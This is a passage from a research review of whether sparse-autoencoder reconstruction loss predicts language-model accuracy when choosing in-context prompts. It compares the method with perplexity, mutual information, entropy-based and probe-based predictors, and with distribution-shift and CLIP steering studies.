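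That has limited bearing on choosing prompts. Ma and colleagues measured how predictable the effects of features were, not whether the model answered correctly. They also pooled six SAEs, which mixes differences between SAEs with differences between prompts. If the SAEs with the highest FVU happened to have features whose effects add up well, the pooled correlation would be negative even if FVU were unrelated to the mistakes within each SAE. Whenever they removed features, they left the part the SAE misses in place, so the experiment could not show whether that part helps the model answer.

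## When does worse reconstruction go with worse answers?

A high reconstruction loss should go with worse answers when the input is unlike the data used to train the model and the SAE. Experiments with misspelt text partly support this, since typos lower accuracy and raise a score that includes reconstruction loss. But the experiments don't show whether the loss itself rises as accuracy falls. They also use corrupted text, whereas SAE-GPS only swaps one set of clean exemplars for another.

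### A score for unfamiliar inputs

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations that are common in its training text. Under distribution shift, when later inputs differ from that text, an activation may point in directions for which the SAE has no features. The language model may also have seen few such inputs in its own training. The unfamiliar inputs would then cause both poor reconstruction and poor answers, so a high reconstruction loss would indicate that the model's answers are more likely to be wrong.

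Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, expect an unfamiliar input to have a high reconstruction loss, to need many features, or both. They combine the two signs in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss divided by $s$, the median loss on the SAE's training data. In the second term, $f_i(x)$ is the score of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. It is about 1.4 for a feature active on one training example in five, and 6.9 for a feature active on one in a thousand.

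Suppose an activation has twice the median loss, and both of these features are active with a score of 3. Its energy is 2 + 3 × 1.4 + 3 × 6.9, or about 26.9. Without the rare feature, its energy would be 6.2.

Because $s$ is the same for every input, dividing by it changes the scale of the loss but not how inputs rank. A longer activation vector therefore still tends to have a higher first term, and also a higher second term because feature scores grow with the vector's length.

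### Misspelt stories

The most controlled test uses a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. Suresh and colleagues trained it from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so misspellings are new to both the model and its SAE.

Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. None of these changes alters the length of a word, and the model reads one character at a time, so a misspelt story has the same number of tokens as the original. This rules out token position as an explanation.

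At layer 6, the mean energy was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words, a rise of about 8%. Correctly spelt text in an unfamiliar style also scored higher than the clean stories, at 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used a public SAE for layer 19 from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The mean energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words. The scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more than they did in the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training.

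It is unclear how much of these increases comes from reconstruction loss. In the formula, the reconstruction term is about 1 for a typical training activation, so nearly all of a mean energy of 527.9 should come from the features. For reconstruction alone to add 40.8, the average loss would have to rise by about 40 times the training median. Suresh and colleagues say their scaling puts the two terms on a similar scale, so their calculation may differ from the printed formula. They also say typos increase the reconstruction loss, but don't give separate figures for it.

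The energy score is good at detecting typos. For the small model, the table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen misspelt sample looks more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its predictions. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

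| Measure | AUC, typos in 20% of words | AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Energy is clearly better than entropy at detecting whether a text contains typos, but it has a smaller advantage over Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't need an SAE. These figures don't measure whether the model handles the text badly.

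A fine-tuning experiment comes closer to measuring performance. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt samples into ten groups by energy and trained a copy of the small model on each. On new misspelt text, the copies trained on high-energy samples had a prediction loss about 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-energy group. High energy thus seems to mark text that the model can still learn from. But the experiment measured performance after further training, so it doesn't show that the original model predicted those samples worse.

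### Misspelt exam questions

Suresh and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, the same exam questions Cho and colleagues used. They added typos to the questions but left numerals, instructions and Llama's exemplars unchanged. They also tested two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and repeated part of the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised.

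| Model and test | No typos | 5% of words | 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, MMLU | 91.3% | 86.5% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 53.7% | | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | | 59.5% |

Llama lost a surprisingly large 15.7 percentage points on MMLU when one word in 20 had a typo, but only 7.4 points on MMLU-CF when three words in four did. Memorisation might explain some of the difference, if a typo stops the model from recognising a question it has seen before. In that case, the drop on MMLU overstates how much typos harm the model's understanding.

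As typos increased, the number of active SAE features in Llama rose by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF, and accuracy fell. This does not show that the questions with more active features are the ones Llama gets wrong. It is also weak evidence about reconstruction loss, because the number of active features predicts that loss poorly. Suresh and colleagues report no correlation between reconstruction loss alone and accuracy, and they computed Llama's energy scores on stories instead of exam questions.

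The feature count has another problem in Llama, whose tokeniser often splits a misspelt word into more tokens than the correct one. In the small model, Suresh and colleagues counted the distinct features active anywhere in the text. If they did the same for Llama, longer token sequences would raise the count even if no single activation became more complicated.

They also tried to reverse the effect of a shift by training small additions to Llama that moved its SAE features on faulty speech transcripts towards the average for the correct text. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. But its score on the correct text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may have little to do with repairing the damage from the shift.

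### Steering images only when reconstruction is good

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction error to decide when an intervention on CLIP is safe. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's activation vector with a vector for each possible label. The intervention strengthens the SAE features active for an image and adds the resulting change to the image's activation.

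If $b$ is the centre that the SAE has learned, roughly the average activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering, the new activation before rescaling is

$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x)$$

The second term is the useful change, which exaggerates how the image differs from the average. The third term adds the SAE's reconstruction error, and the ratio of its length to the second term's is about the square root of the FVU. The error is a little under half as long as the useful change at an FVU of 0.21, and about 1.4 times as long at 1.93.

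Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on three image collections together. Steering with it changed the accuracy of two versions of CLIP as follows:

| Image collection | FVU | Change, ViT-B/32 | Change, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.21 | +3.56 points | +4.26 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet (mixed objects) | 0.44 | +3.09 points | +2.75 points |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1.93 | −2.95 points | −5.84 points |

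Higher reconstruction error goes with worse performance here, but partly because steering puts that error into the model, which SAE-GPS never does.

They then added a gate that leaves an image unsteered if its FVU is above a threshold. They set the threshold without labels, using the distribution of FVU on training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives results for ViT-B/32 with the threshold at the 99th percentile, including results on six collections the SAE was not trained on.

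| Image collection | CLIP alone | Always steered | Gated | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.5% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.8% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 7.0% |
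| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.9% |
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.1% |

The gate prevents the large losses on aircraft, scenes and birds, but it also removes some gains elsewhere. It works less well on EuroSAT. When a stricter threshold was used and 54% of the satellite images were steered, accuracy was 30.39%, lower than with no steering or with steering on every image. Steering the remaining, higher-FVU 46% would have raised accuracy slightly.

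The table also allows a rough test of whether CLIP itself does worse on images that the SAE reconstructs badly. More than 99% of the food images were above the FVU threshold, yet CLIP classified food more accurately than any other collection. Most satellite images were below the threshold, and CLIP got fewer than a third right. Across the nine collections, the rank correlation between the share of images below the threshold and CLIP's accuracy is about 0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine collections.

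This is probably because a model can have learned about kinds of input that the SAE was not trained on. This SAE was not trained on a food dataset, but CLIP has evidently learned a good deal about food. Poor reconstruction can predict poor answers only if the SAE's training data covers roughly what the model has learned.

### Distribution shift in language models

Most research on language models tests whether the SAE still describes the model well, not whether the model still answers well. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose that a shift rotates the main directions in which activations vary, while the SAE's features keep pointing in the old ones. In a small artificial network, reconstruction error rose steadily as they made the inputs less like the training data. The error stayed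 nearly flat when they realigned the SAE's decoder with the new directions, so the new activations were not inherently harder to reconstruct.

In real language models, the effects were small. When Lim and colleagues spliced unadapted SAEs into GPT-2 Small, cross-entropy changed by 0.019 on web text from after the model's training, 0.009 on financial filings and 0.041 on prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. They give no comparable figure for familiar text, so we can't tell how much of the change the distribution shift caused. In Llama 3.1 8B, realigning the SAE decoder reduced the change on the hallucination prompts only from 0.065 to 0.060.

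The SAE's training text also matters. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained some SAEs on text the language model had generated and others on web text, then spliced them into the model and tested them on several text collections. SAEs trained on FineWeb, a web collection, damaged the model's predictions considerably more than those trained on its own text. SAEs trained on The Pile, another large collection, did about as well as the ones trained on the model's text. The paper does not relate reconstruction error to the language model's own accuracy.

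The damage from splicing in an SAE can also be low because the model is failing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, compared English text with random tokens:

| Model and input | Prediction loss with the SAE in place | Average difference from the untouched model | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, English | 6.39 bits | 0.50 bits | 60.3 |
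| Gemma 2B, random tokens | 18.78 bits | 0.14 bits | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, English | 7.35 bits | 0.22 bits | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, random tokens | 16.19 bits | 0.06 bits | 78.9 |

The SAE seems to harm predictions less on random tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explain that the model can only guess at these tokens, with or without the SAE, so the two sets of predictions agree. The number of active features does rise, as expected. They do not report the squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions, so this result doesn't show whether reconstruction loss rises or falls.

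An imperfect reconstruction can improve predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing a base-model SAE into Gemma 2 9B IT sometimes lowered its cross-entropy on user prompts. They suggest that instruction tuning trains the model to write responses, not to predict what users write, so the model without the SAE need not predict user prompts well. The change in cross-entropy is therefore a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

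### Why the findings may not conflict

| | Cho, Kwon and Hockenmaier | Suresh and colleagues | Chatzoudis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Exemplars, with clean test items | Spelling or style of the text | Images and image collections |
| Activations measured | Last token | Average over all tokens | One summary vector per image |
| Measure | Raw reconstruction loss | Energy score | FVU |
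| SAE | JumpReLU, for Gemma | ReLU, with a penalty on the sum of the scores | TopK |
| Higher values go with | Better answers | Typos, which lower accuracy | Less benefit from steering |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably which part of the prompt changes. Cho and colleagues change the exemplars but keep the same review, and all the exemplars come from the same dataset, so the prompts should be about equally familiar to the model. Suresh and colleagues keep the exemplars fixed and corrupt the question, which is closer to comparing easy and hard test items. When Cho and colleagues made that comparison, they also found a lower reconstruction loss on the reviews that the model always gets right.

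The relationship could also depend on which tokens the loss is measured on. A typo directly changes the activations at the misspelt word, which are included in an average over all tokens. The last token of a review prompt is the same colon whether or not the review has typos, so typos can affect its activations only through information carried forward from earlier tokens. Typos could therefore raise the average loss without raising the loss at the last token.

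Normalisation doesn't explain why Suresh and colleagues got a different result, since their first term is the raw loss in different units. The type of SAE probably doesn't explain it either, at least for Gemma, because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can both use more features on a complicated input.

The two effects may have different causes, judging by how they vary across layers. Suresh and colleagues used energy to classify stories as clean or heavily misspelt at each of the small model's eight layers. The classifications agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.87 for every pair of layers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The gains from SAE-GPS, by contrast, depended heavily on the layer. This is only weak evidence, because the models and the sizes of the effects are very different.

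The comparison between languages fits less well, because the loss was lower, not higher, in languages that are rare in the SAE's training text. Shorter activation vectors might be hiding the effect of the shift away from that text.

### Two possible causes of a high loss

One way to reconcile the findings is to suppose that the loss has two parts. One part, $c$, rises when a prompt brings out something useful for the task, or produces a longer activation that happens to go with right answers. The other, $u$, rises when the input is unfamiliar. This is a conjecture, and nobody has measured the two parts separately. In its simplest form,

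$$\text{loss} = c + u, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \text{constant} + a\,c - b\,u$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. If $c$ and $u$ vary independently, then

$$\text{Cov}(\text{loss}, \text{accuracy}) = a\,\text{Var}(c) - b\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The sign of the correlation between loss and accuracy depends on which part varies more. Let $a$ and $b$ both be 1. If changing the exemplars gives $c$ a variance of 4 and $u$ a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.6. If adding typos gives $c$ a variance of 1 and $u$ a variance of 9, the correlation is −0.8. The same SAE and model could thus give correlations of opposite sign in the two experiments.

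A simpler alternative is that accuracy follows an upside-down U, rising with loss up to a point and then falling. Clean prompts would lie on the rising side and badly corrupted ones on the falling side. A single curve for all test items doesn't fit the existing results, because easy reviews have low loss and perfect accuracy, but each item could still have its own curve. To test this, researchers could compare clean and misspelt versions of the same review at equal loss. Accuracy should be equal if each review has a single curve, and lower for the misspelt version if the two-part account is right.

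The two-part account can explain almost any sign of the relationship between loss and accuracy after the fact, so it needs a test that it could fail. Researchers could add more and more typos to the restaurant reviews, keep the exemplars fixed, and measure the raw loss at the last token with the layer 32 SAE. The account predicts that the loss will rise as accuracy falls. If accuracy falls but the loss stays level or also falls, the account is wrong for the loss that SAE-GPS uses. This is a realistic possibility because the loss is low in weak languages.

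## How does it compare with other label-free predictors of accuracy?

Cho and colleagues compared SAE-GPS with the average prompt, majority voting and KATE, but other label-free measures could also rank prompts. The most obvious is the model's confidence in its answer, which doesn't require an SAE. The studies of these other measures don't test reconstruction loss, so we can't tell from them whether choosing the prompt with the highest loss is better or worse than using a simpler measure.

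### Prompt perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8.

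Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that models perform better when a prompt's wording is familiar to them, so low perplexity should go with good performance. They wrote a few instructions for each task, then paraphrased them with GPT-3 and translated them into other languages and back, which gave roughly 90 to 180 versions per task. They combined each version with 1,000 test items and averaged the perplexity. They left out the answers, so the method needs no labels.

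Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On news topics, Meta's OPT 175B scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?". But perplexity did not consistently predict which wording would work. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy in 23 of 28 combinations of model and classification task, but the correlation ranged from −0.81 to 0.24, with a median of only −0.20. On film reviews, the task most similar to restaurant reviews, the correlation was positive for all three OPT models.

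Gonen and colleagues also compared the three lowest-perplexity prompts to their hand-written ones. The low-perplexity prompts scored 1.8 points higher on average with OPT 175B and 2.3 points higher with Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from −12.5 to +10.2 points.

These prompts contained instructions but no exemplars. A set of exemplars might have high perplexity just because one review mentions an unusual dish. To address a similar problem, *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* compares a correct version of a prompt with an incorrect one and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the words that matter.

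Perplexity and reconstruction loss might lead to opposite choices of prompt. If unfamiliar text raises the loss, low-perplexity prompts would tend to have low loss, and SAE-GPS would not select them. Prompt length seems less important. When Gonen and colleagues used it in place of perplexity, they found weak positive correlations with performance, almost none of them significant. This is slight evidence that length isn't why SAE-GPS works, although sets of exemplars vary in length much more than instructions do.

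### Mutual information between input and answer

With a good prompt, the model's answers should depend on the test item. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used mutual information to measure this. For a prompt $p$ and $N$ unlabelled inputs $x_i$, they estimate

$$I(p) = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_p(Y \mid x_i)\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H\big(P_p(Y \mid x_i)\big)$$

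Here $P_p(Y \mid x_i)$ is the model's probability for each possible answer, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Mutual information is high if the model is confident about each input but gives different answers to different inputs.

Suppose four prompts lead to these probabilities for a positive and a negative review, with entropy in bits:

| Prompt | P("positive"), positive review | P("positive"), negative review | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
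|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The measure correctly ranks A above B, which always leads to "positive", and above C, which leads to no clear answer. It gives A the same score as D, which leads to the wrong answer on both reviews. Such a complete reversal is probably rare, but it shows that a label-free measure can score wrong answers as highly as right ones.

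Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates (wordings to put around the test item) for each of eight datasets. With GPT-3 175B, the template with the highest mutual information closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one, and it was the best template on three datasets. They estimated mutual information from 500 inputs, but two were enough to choose a template far better than average. The method was less reliable with smaller models.

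It could also use less compute than SAE-GPS, because it chooses one prompt for the whole task. Scoring 15 prompts on 500 reviews takes 7,500 passes through the model, and answering the 1,120 restaurant reviews takes 1,120 more, for a total of 8,620. SAE-GPS takes about 11,600 passes for the same reviews, and the difference grows with each additional review.

SAE-GPS probably did better than the best fixed prompt by changing prompts between reviews. Using mutual information to choose one prompt for all the reviews might therefore gain less than SAE-GPS, even if it finds the best prompt available.

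### Entropy of the predicted labels

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied the order of exemplars. With the same four exemplars, some orders gave over 85% accuracy on film-review sentiment and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often. Lu and colleagues look for such orders without using labelled test data:

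1. List the possible orders of the exemplars (24 for four exemplars).
2. Let the model continue the text after each order, so that it makes up new inputs, and discard the labels it generates with them.
3. Have the model classify all the made-up inputs using each order.
4. Score each order by entropy and keep the four with the highest scores.

They use two scores. If $q_v$ is the share of the $M$ made-up inputs that receive label $v$, and $P_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the labels for input $i$, then

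$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v, \qquad \text{LocalE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(P_i)$$

GlobalE is high when the model predicts all the labels about equally often, and LocalE is high when its predictions on individual inputs are uncertain. Across 11 classification tasks and several models, choosing orders by GlobalE improved scores by a relative 13% on average, and choosing them by LocalE improved scores by 9.6%.

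GlobalE helped the largest model much less. Averaged over the 11 tasks, it raised GPT-2 1.5B's score from 61.8 to 69.4, but GPT-3 175B's score only from 80.6 to 81.7. The four best orders would have given GPT-3 a score of 84.2. *LAMPO* (2024), which studied classification into ordered categories, also found that GlobalE generally beat ordinary ICL.

GlobalE gives higher scores to balanced predictions, which could be a problem for restaurant reviews because 65% of them are positive. A perfect classifier would have a label entropy of 1.28 bits on that test set, while a worse one that used each label for a third of the reviews would have 1.58. Made-up inputs may reduce this problem, since they come from prompts with balanced exemplars and may be fairly balanced themselves. The first term of mutual information has the same bias, but its inputs come from the real dataset.

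Sorensen and colleagues point out that LocalE is the same quantity as the average entropy in their formula, but used in the opposite way. Lu and colleagues choose orders with high average entropy, while mutual information is higher when average entropy is low. Both methods worked, probably because confidence can have different causes. A model that always chooses "positive" may be very confident, so high entropy is a good sign if many candidates have that fault. Mutual information penalises the fault separately, so the remaining confidence is more likely to reflect knowledge. Reconstruction loss may have a similar problem, because it seems to go with right answers in some comparisons and wrong answers in others.

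*Order Matters* (2025) uses labels to choose the order of exemplars. It tries 128 random orders of each set and picks the one with the highest accuracy on a labelled development set.

### Confidence and answer entropy

For a task with fixed labels, the model's confidence is the probability of the label it chooses, divided by the total probability of all the labels. If the model is well calibrated, answers with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time, and its average confidence on a test set equals its accuracy.

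In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) use the whole distribution of the model's confidence scores instead of the average. They sort the scores on the test items, summarise them as percentiles and call the result a confidence profile. A small regression model, trained on other datasets where accuracy is known, then predicts accuracy from this profile. The method therefore needs labels for those datasets but not for the new one.

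They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using three to five exemplars per prompt. On average, the estimates were about as good as measuring accuracy on 40 labelled test items. But a crude estimate often did well too. On MMLU, assuming that accuracy would equal the average on other subjects gave a smaller error than the best regression model for three of the four language models.

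The confidence profiles worked poorly for choosing prompts. The chosen prompt beat the average prompt in only seven of 12 settings, and it achieved 15.6% of the gain possible with the best prompt. On MMLU, the estimates were typically off by about four or five points, which is more than the difference between many prompts. A method can therefore estimate how well a model does on a task and still be of little use for choosing exemplars.

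Recent results are better for predicting which individual answers are wrong. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for the four answer letters on MMLU. This label-free measure had an AUC of 0.805, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 80% of the time.

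The earlier rough estimate of the within-item correlation between reconstruction loss and accuracy for restaurant reviews was 0.08. For a review that the model gets right with half of all prompts, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 if the losses are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers. This looks much weaker than the result for entropy, but the comparison isn't fair because Patel and colleagues compared different questions, whereas SAE-GPS compares prompts for the same question. Entropy may be good at identifying hard questions but bad at choosing exemplars for them.

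A direct comparison would be easy to run. For each test item, researchers could choose from the same 15 candidate prompts as SAE-GPS, picking the one that gives the highest confidence. This would require 15 full passes per item instead of about 10.3, but no SAE. The method might fail if one prompt makes the model overconfident, since that prompt would be chosen too often. Instruction tuning could also make confidence less reliable. Fu and colleagues avoided instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, while Cho and colleagues used only such models.

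### Activations that predict errors

A linear probe predicts whether an answer is correct directly from an activation $x$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples with known correct answers. An SAE version replaces $x$ with the scores of some of the SAE's features. Unlike reconstruction loss, both versions need labels for training, but they can learn whether a high value predicts a right or wrong answer.

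In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector for Gemma 2 9B on 1,440 labelled answers. They chose 100 SAE features from layers 23 to 35 that favoured the wrong answer over the right one. The table shows the detector's AUC on new answers from its training dataset, HaluEval, and on questions from a different one, TriviaQA. The table also includes semantic entropy, a label-free method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree.

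| Method | Labels for training | AUC, HaluEval | AUC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | Yes | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on ordinary activations | Yes | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The probe on ordinary activations did better than semantic entropy on familiar data but worse on trivia. Training on labels can therefore be a disadvantage when the labels come from a different kind of task. HalluSAE also lost accuracy on trivia, but it still did better than both.

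Chen and colleagues chose layers by measuring the squared distance between an answer's SAE feature scores and the average scores for correct answers. This distance was larger for wrong answers, and the gap grew about twentyfold from layer 23 to layer 35. However, the distance is between two sets of feature scores, so it doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activation.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, examined SAE features in Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. Their probes distinguished wrong from right answers at the last token of the prompt with an average AUC of 0.715. They also adapted HalluSAE to these models and got 0.775, but randomly chosen active features reached 0.761, so selecting features carefully made almost no difference.

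Each HalluSAE feature was checked for dependence on the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers and superficial properties of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these four checks. This threshold is strict, since about 59% of features would fail in a given setting if the four rankings were unrelated. But far more of them, 95.5%, failed in every setting that used them. Many of the features may therefore predict errors by picking up on the format of the question.

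Changing the features rarely corrected an answer. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues altered selected features in the question or the answer options, 0.19% of initially wrong answers became correct, compared with 0.06% when they altered random features.

### Do uncertainty and correctness share features?

Patel and colleagues looked for two kinds of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Uncertainty features are more active on high-entropy correct answers than on low-entropy correct ones. Incorrectness features are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty criterion, 255 met only the incorrectness criterion and 102 met both.

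The 102 shared features were the best predictors. A classifier using just three of them at layer 18 of 32 had an AUC of 0.787. Answer entropy did slightly better, at 0.805, and needs no labels, but it requires a pass through all the layers. Features linked only to incorrectness predicted errors little better than chance.

Switching off 55 of the shared features raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, and switching off 39 raised Gemma's from 67.7% to 67.9%. The Llama gain is similar to SAE-GPS's gain on MMLU. Switching off features didn't require a search over prompts, but choosing which ones to switch off required labelled questions.

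The division of features into separate kinds is less well supported than the prediction results. When Patel and colleagues used a looser definition of "uncertain", only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features stayed in that group, and most moved into the shared group. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Uncertainty and correctness probably share some features, but we can't tell how many from these counts.

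### Simple baselines can remove an apparent advantage

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods, such as logistic regression, that used the model's ordinary activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

The "quiver of arrows" test compares two sets of methods, one with only simpler methods and one that also includes SAE probes. For each task, the best method in each set is chosen on validation data and scored on separate test data. If SAE probes offered something new, the larger set should have scored higher. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no consistent benefit with little data or unbalanced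 classes. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in the text but restricted the baselines to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. After they added a baseline that could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

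An SAE feature could also score well for the wrong reason. One feature distinguished human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Logistic regression on ordinary activations also revealed this pattern.

These experiments tested SAE features, not reconstruction loss, so they don't show that SAE-GPS would lose to a simpler method. Hao and colleagues also chose better exemplars with SAE features than with raw activations, which is some evidence that SAEs can help in ICL. But SAE-GPS has so far beaten only baselines that don't measure the model's response to an individual prompt. It still needs to be compared with answer confidence, activation length and prompt length on the same candidates.

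### The predictors side by side

Every method that uses exemplars needs labels for them, so the table lists only the labels needed beyond those. A "partial pass" stops at the layer whose activations the method uses.

| Predictor | Additional labels | Access to the model | Cost per prompt | Evidence under ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (higher is better) | None | Activations, plus an SAE | Partial pass per test item | Gains of 1.3 to 3.0 points over the average prompt; three tasks, two models |
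| Perplexity (lower is better), Gonen and colleagues | None | Token probabilities | One pass per sampled input | None; tested on instructions without exemplars |
| Mutual information (higher is better), Sorensen and colleagues | None | Answer probabilities | One pass per sampled input | Closed 90% of the gap to the best template with GPT-3 175B; did not compare sets of exemplars |
| GlobalE (higher is better), Lu and colleagues | None | Generated text and predicted labels | One pass per made-up input, plus generating the inputs | 13% average relative gain from reordering exemplars; 11 tasks |
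| Confidence profile, Fu and colleagues | From other datasets | Answer probabilities | One pass per test item | 15.6% of the best prompt's gain |
| Answer entropy (lower is better), Patel and colleagues | None | Answer probabilities | One pass per test item | No comparison of exemplars; AUC of 0.805 across MMLU questions |
| Probe on ordinary activations, Chen and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Activations | Partial pass per test item | No comparison of exemplars; AUC of 0.64 to 0.79 |
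| SAE features, Chen and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Activations, plus an SAE | Partial pass per test item | No comparison of exemplars; AUC of 0.72 to 0.93 |

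## What would make reconstruction loss a reliable proxy?

Researchers could use reconstruction loss as a proxy for accuracy in three ways, each of which requires a different relationship between the two. To choose a prompt, they need higher loss to go with right answers on the same test item. To flag likely mistakes, they would probably need higher loss to go with wrong answers, since reviews that the model always gets right have lower loss. To estimate accuracy on an unlabelled dataset, they need a given loss to correspond to about the same accuracy on every task. Nobody has run a study that could establish whether any of these relationships holds, but the language models and many of the SAEs it would require are public.

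### Three uses

| Use | What has to hold | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a prompt for a test item | Positive within-item correlation | Selection regret |
| Flagging items the model gets wrong | Between-item correlation with a known sign | Share of wrong answers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| Estimating accuracy on an unlabelled dataset | One formula from loss to accuracy that works across tasks | Average error of the estimate on new tasks |

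The loss could distinguish hard reviews from easy ones but be no help in choosing between prompts. For example, if it were 300 on every easy review and 400 on every hard one regardless of the prompt, it would separate the two groups perfectly, but every prompt would have the same average loss on a given set of reviews.

Suppose that accuracy rises by exactly 0.2 points per unit of average loss on both sentiment tasks. At a loss of 390, restaurant prompts score 80%, and at a loss of 430, laptop prompts score 75%. The loss ranks the prompts perfectly within each task, but the formula fitted to restaurant reviews predicts 88% for the laptop prompts, 13 points too high.

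Researchers who use the loss both for selection and for flagging mistakes could also flag too many answers. SAE-GPS keeps the highest of 15 losses, so its answers all have unusually high losses and would too often exceed a threshold set on ordinary prompts.

### Selection regret

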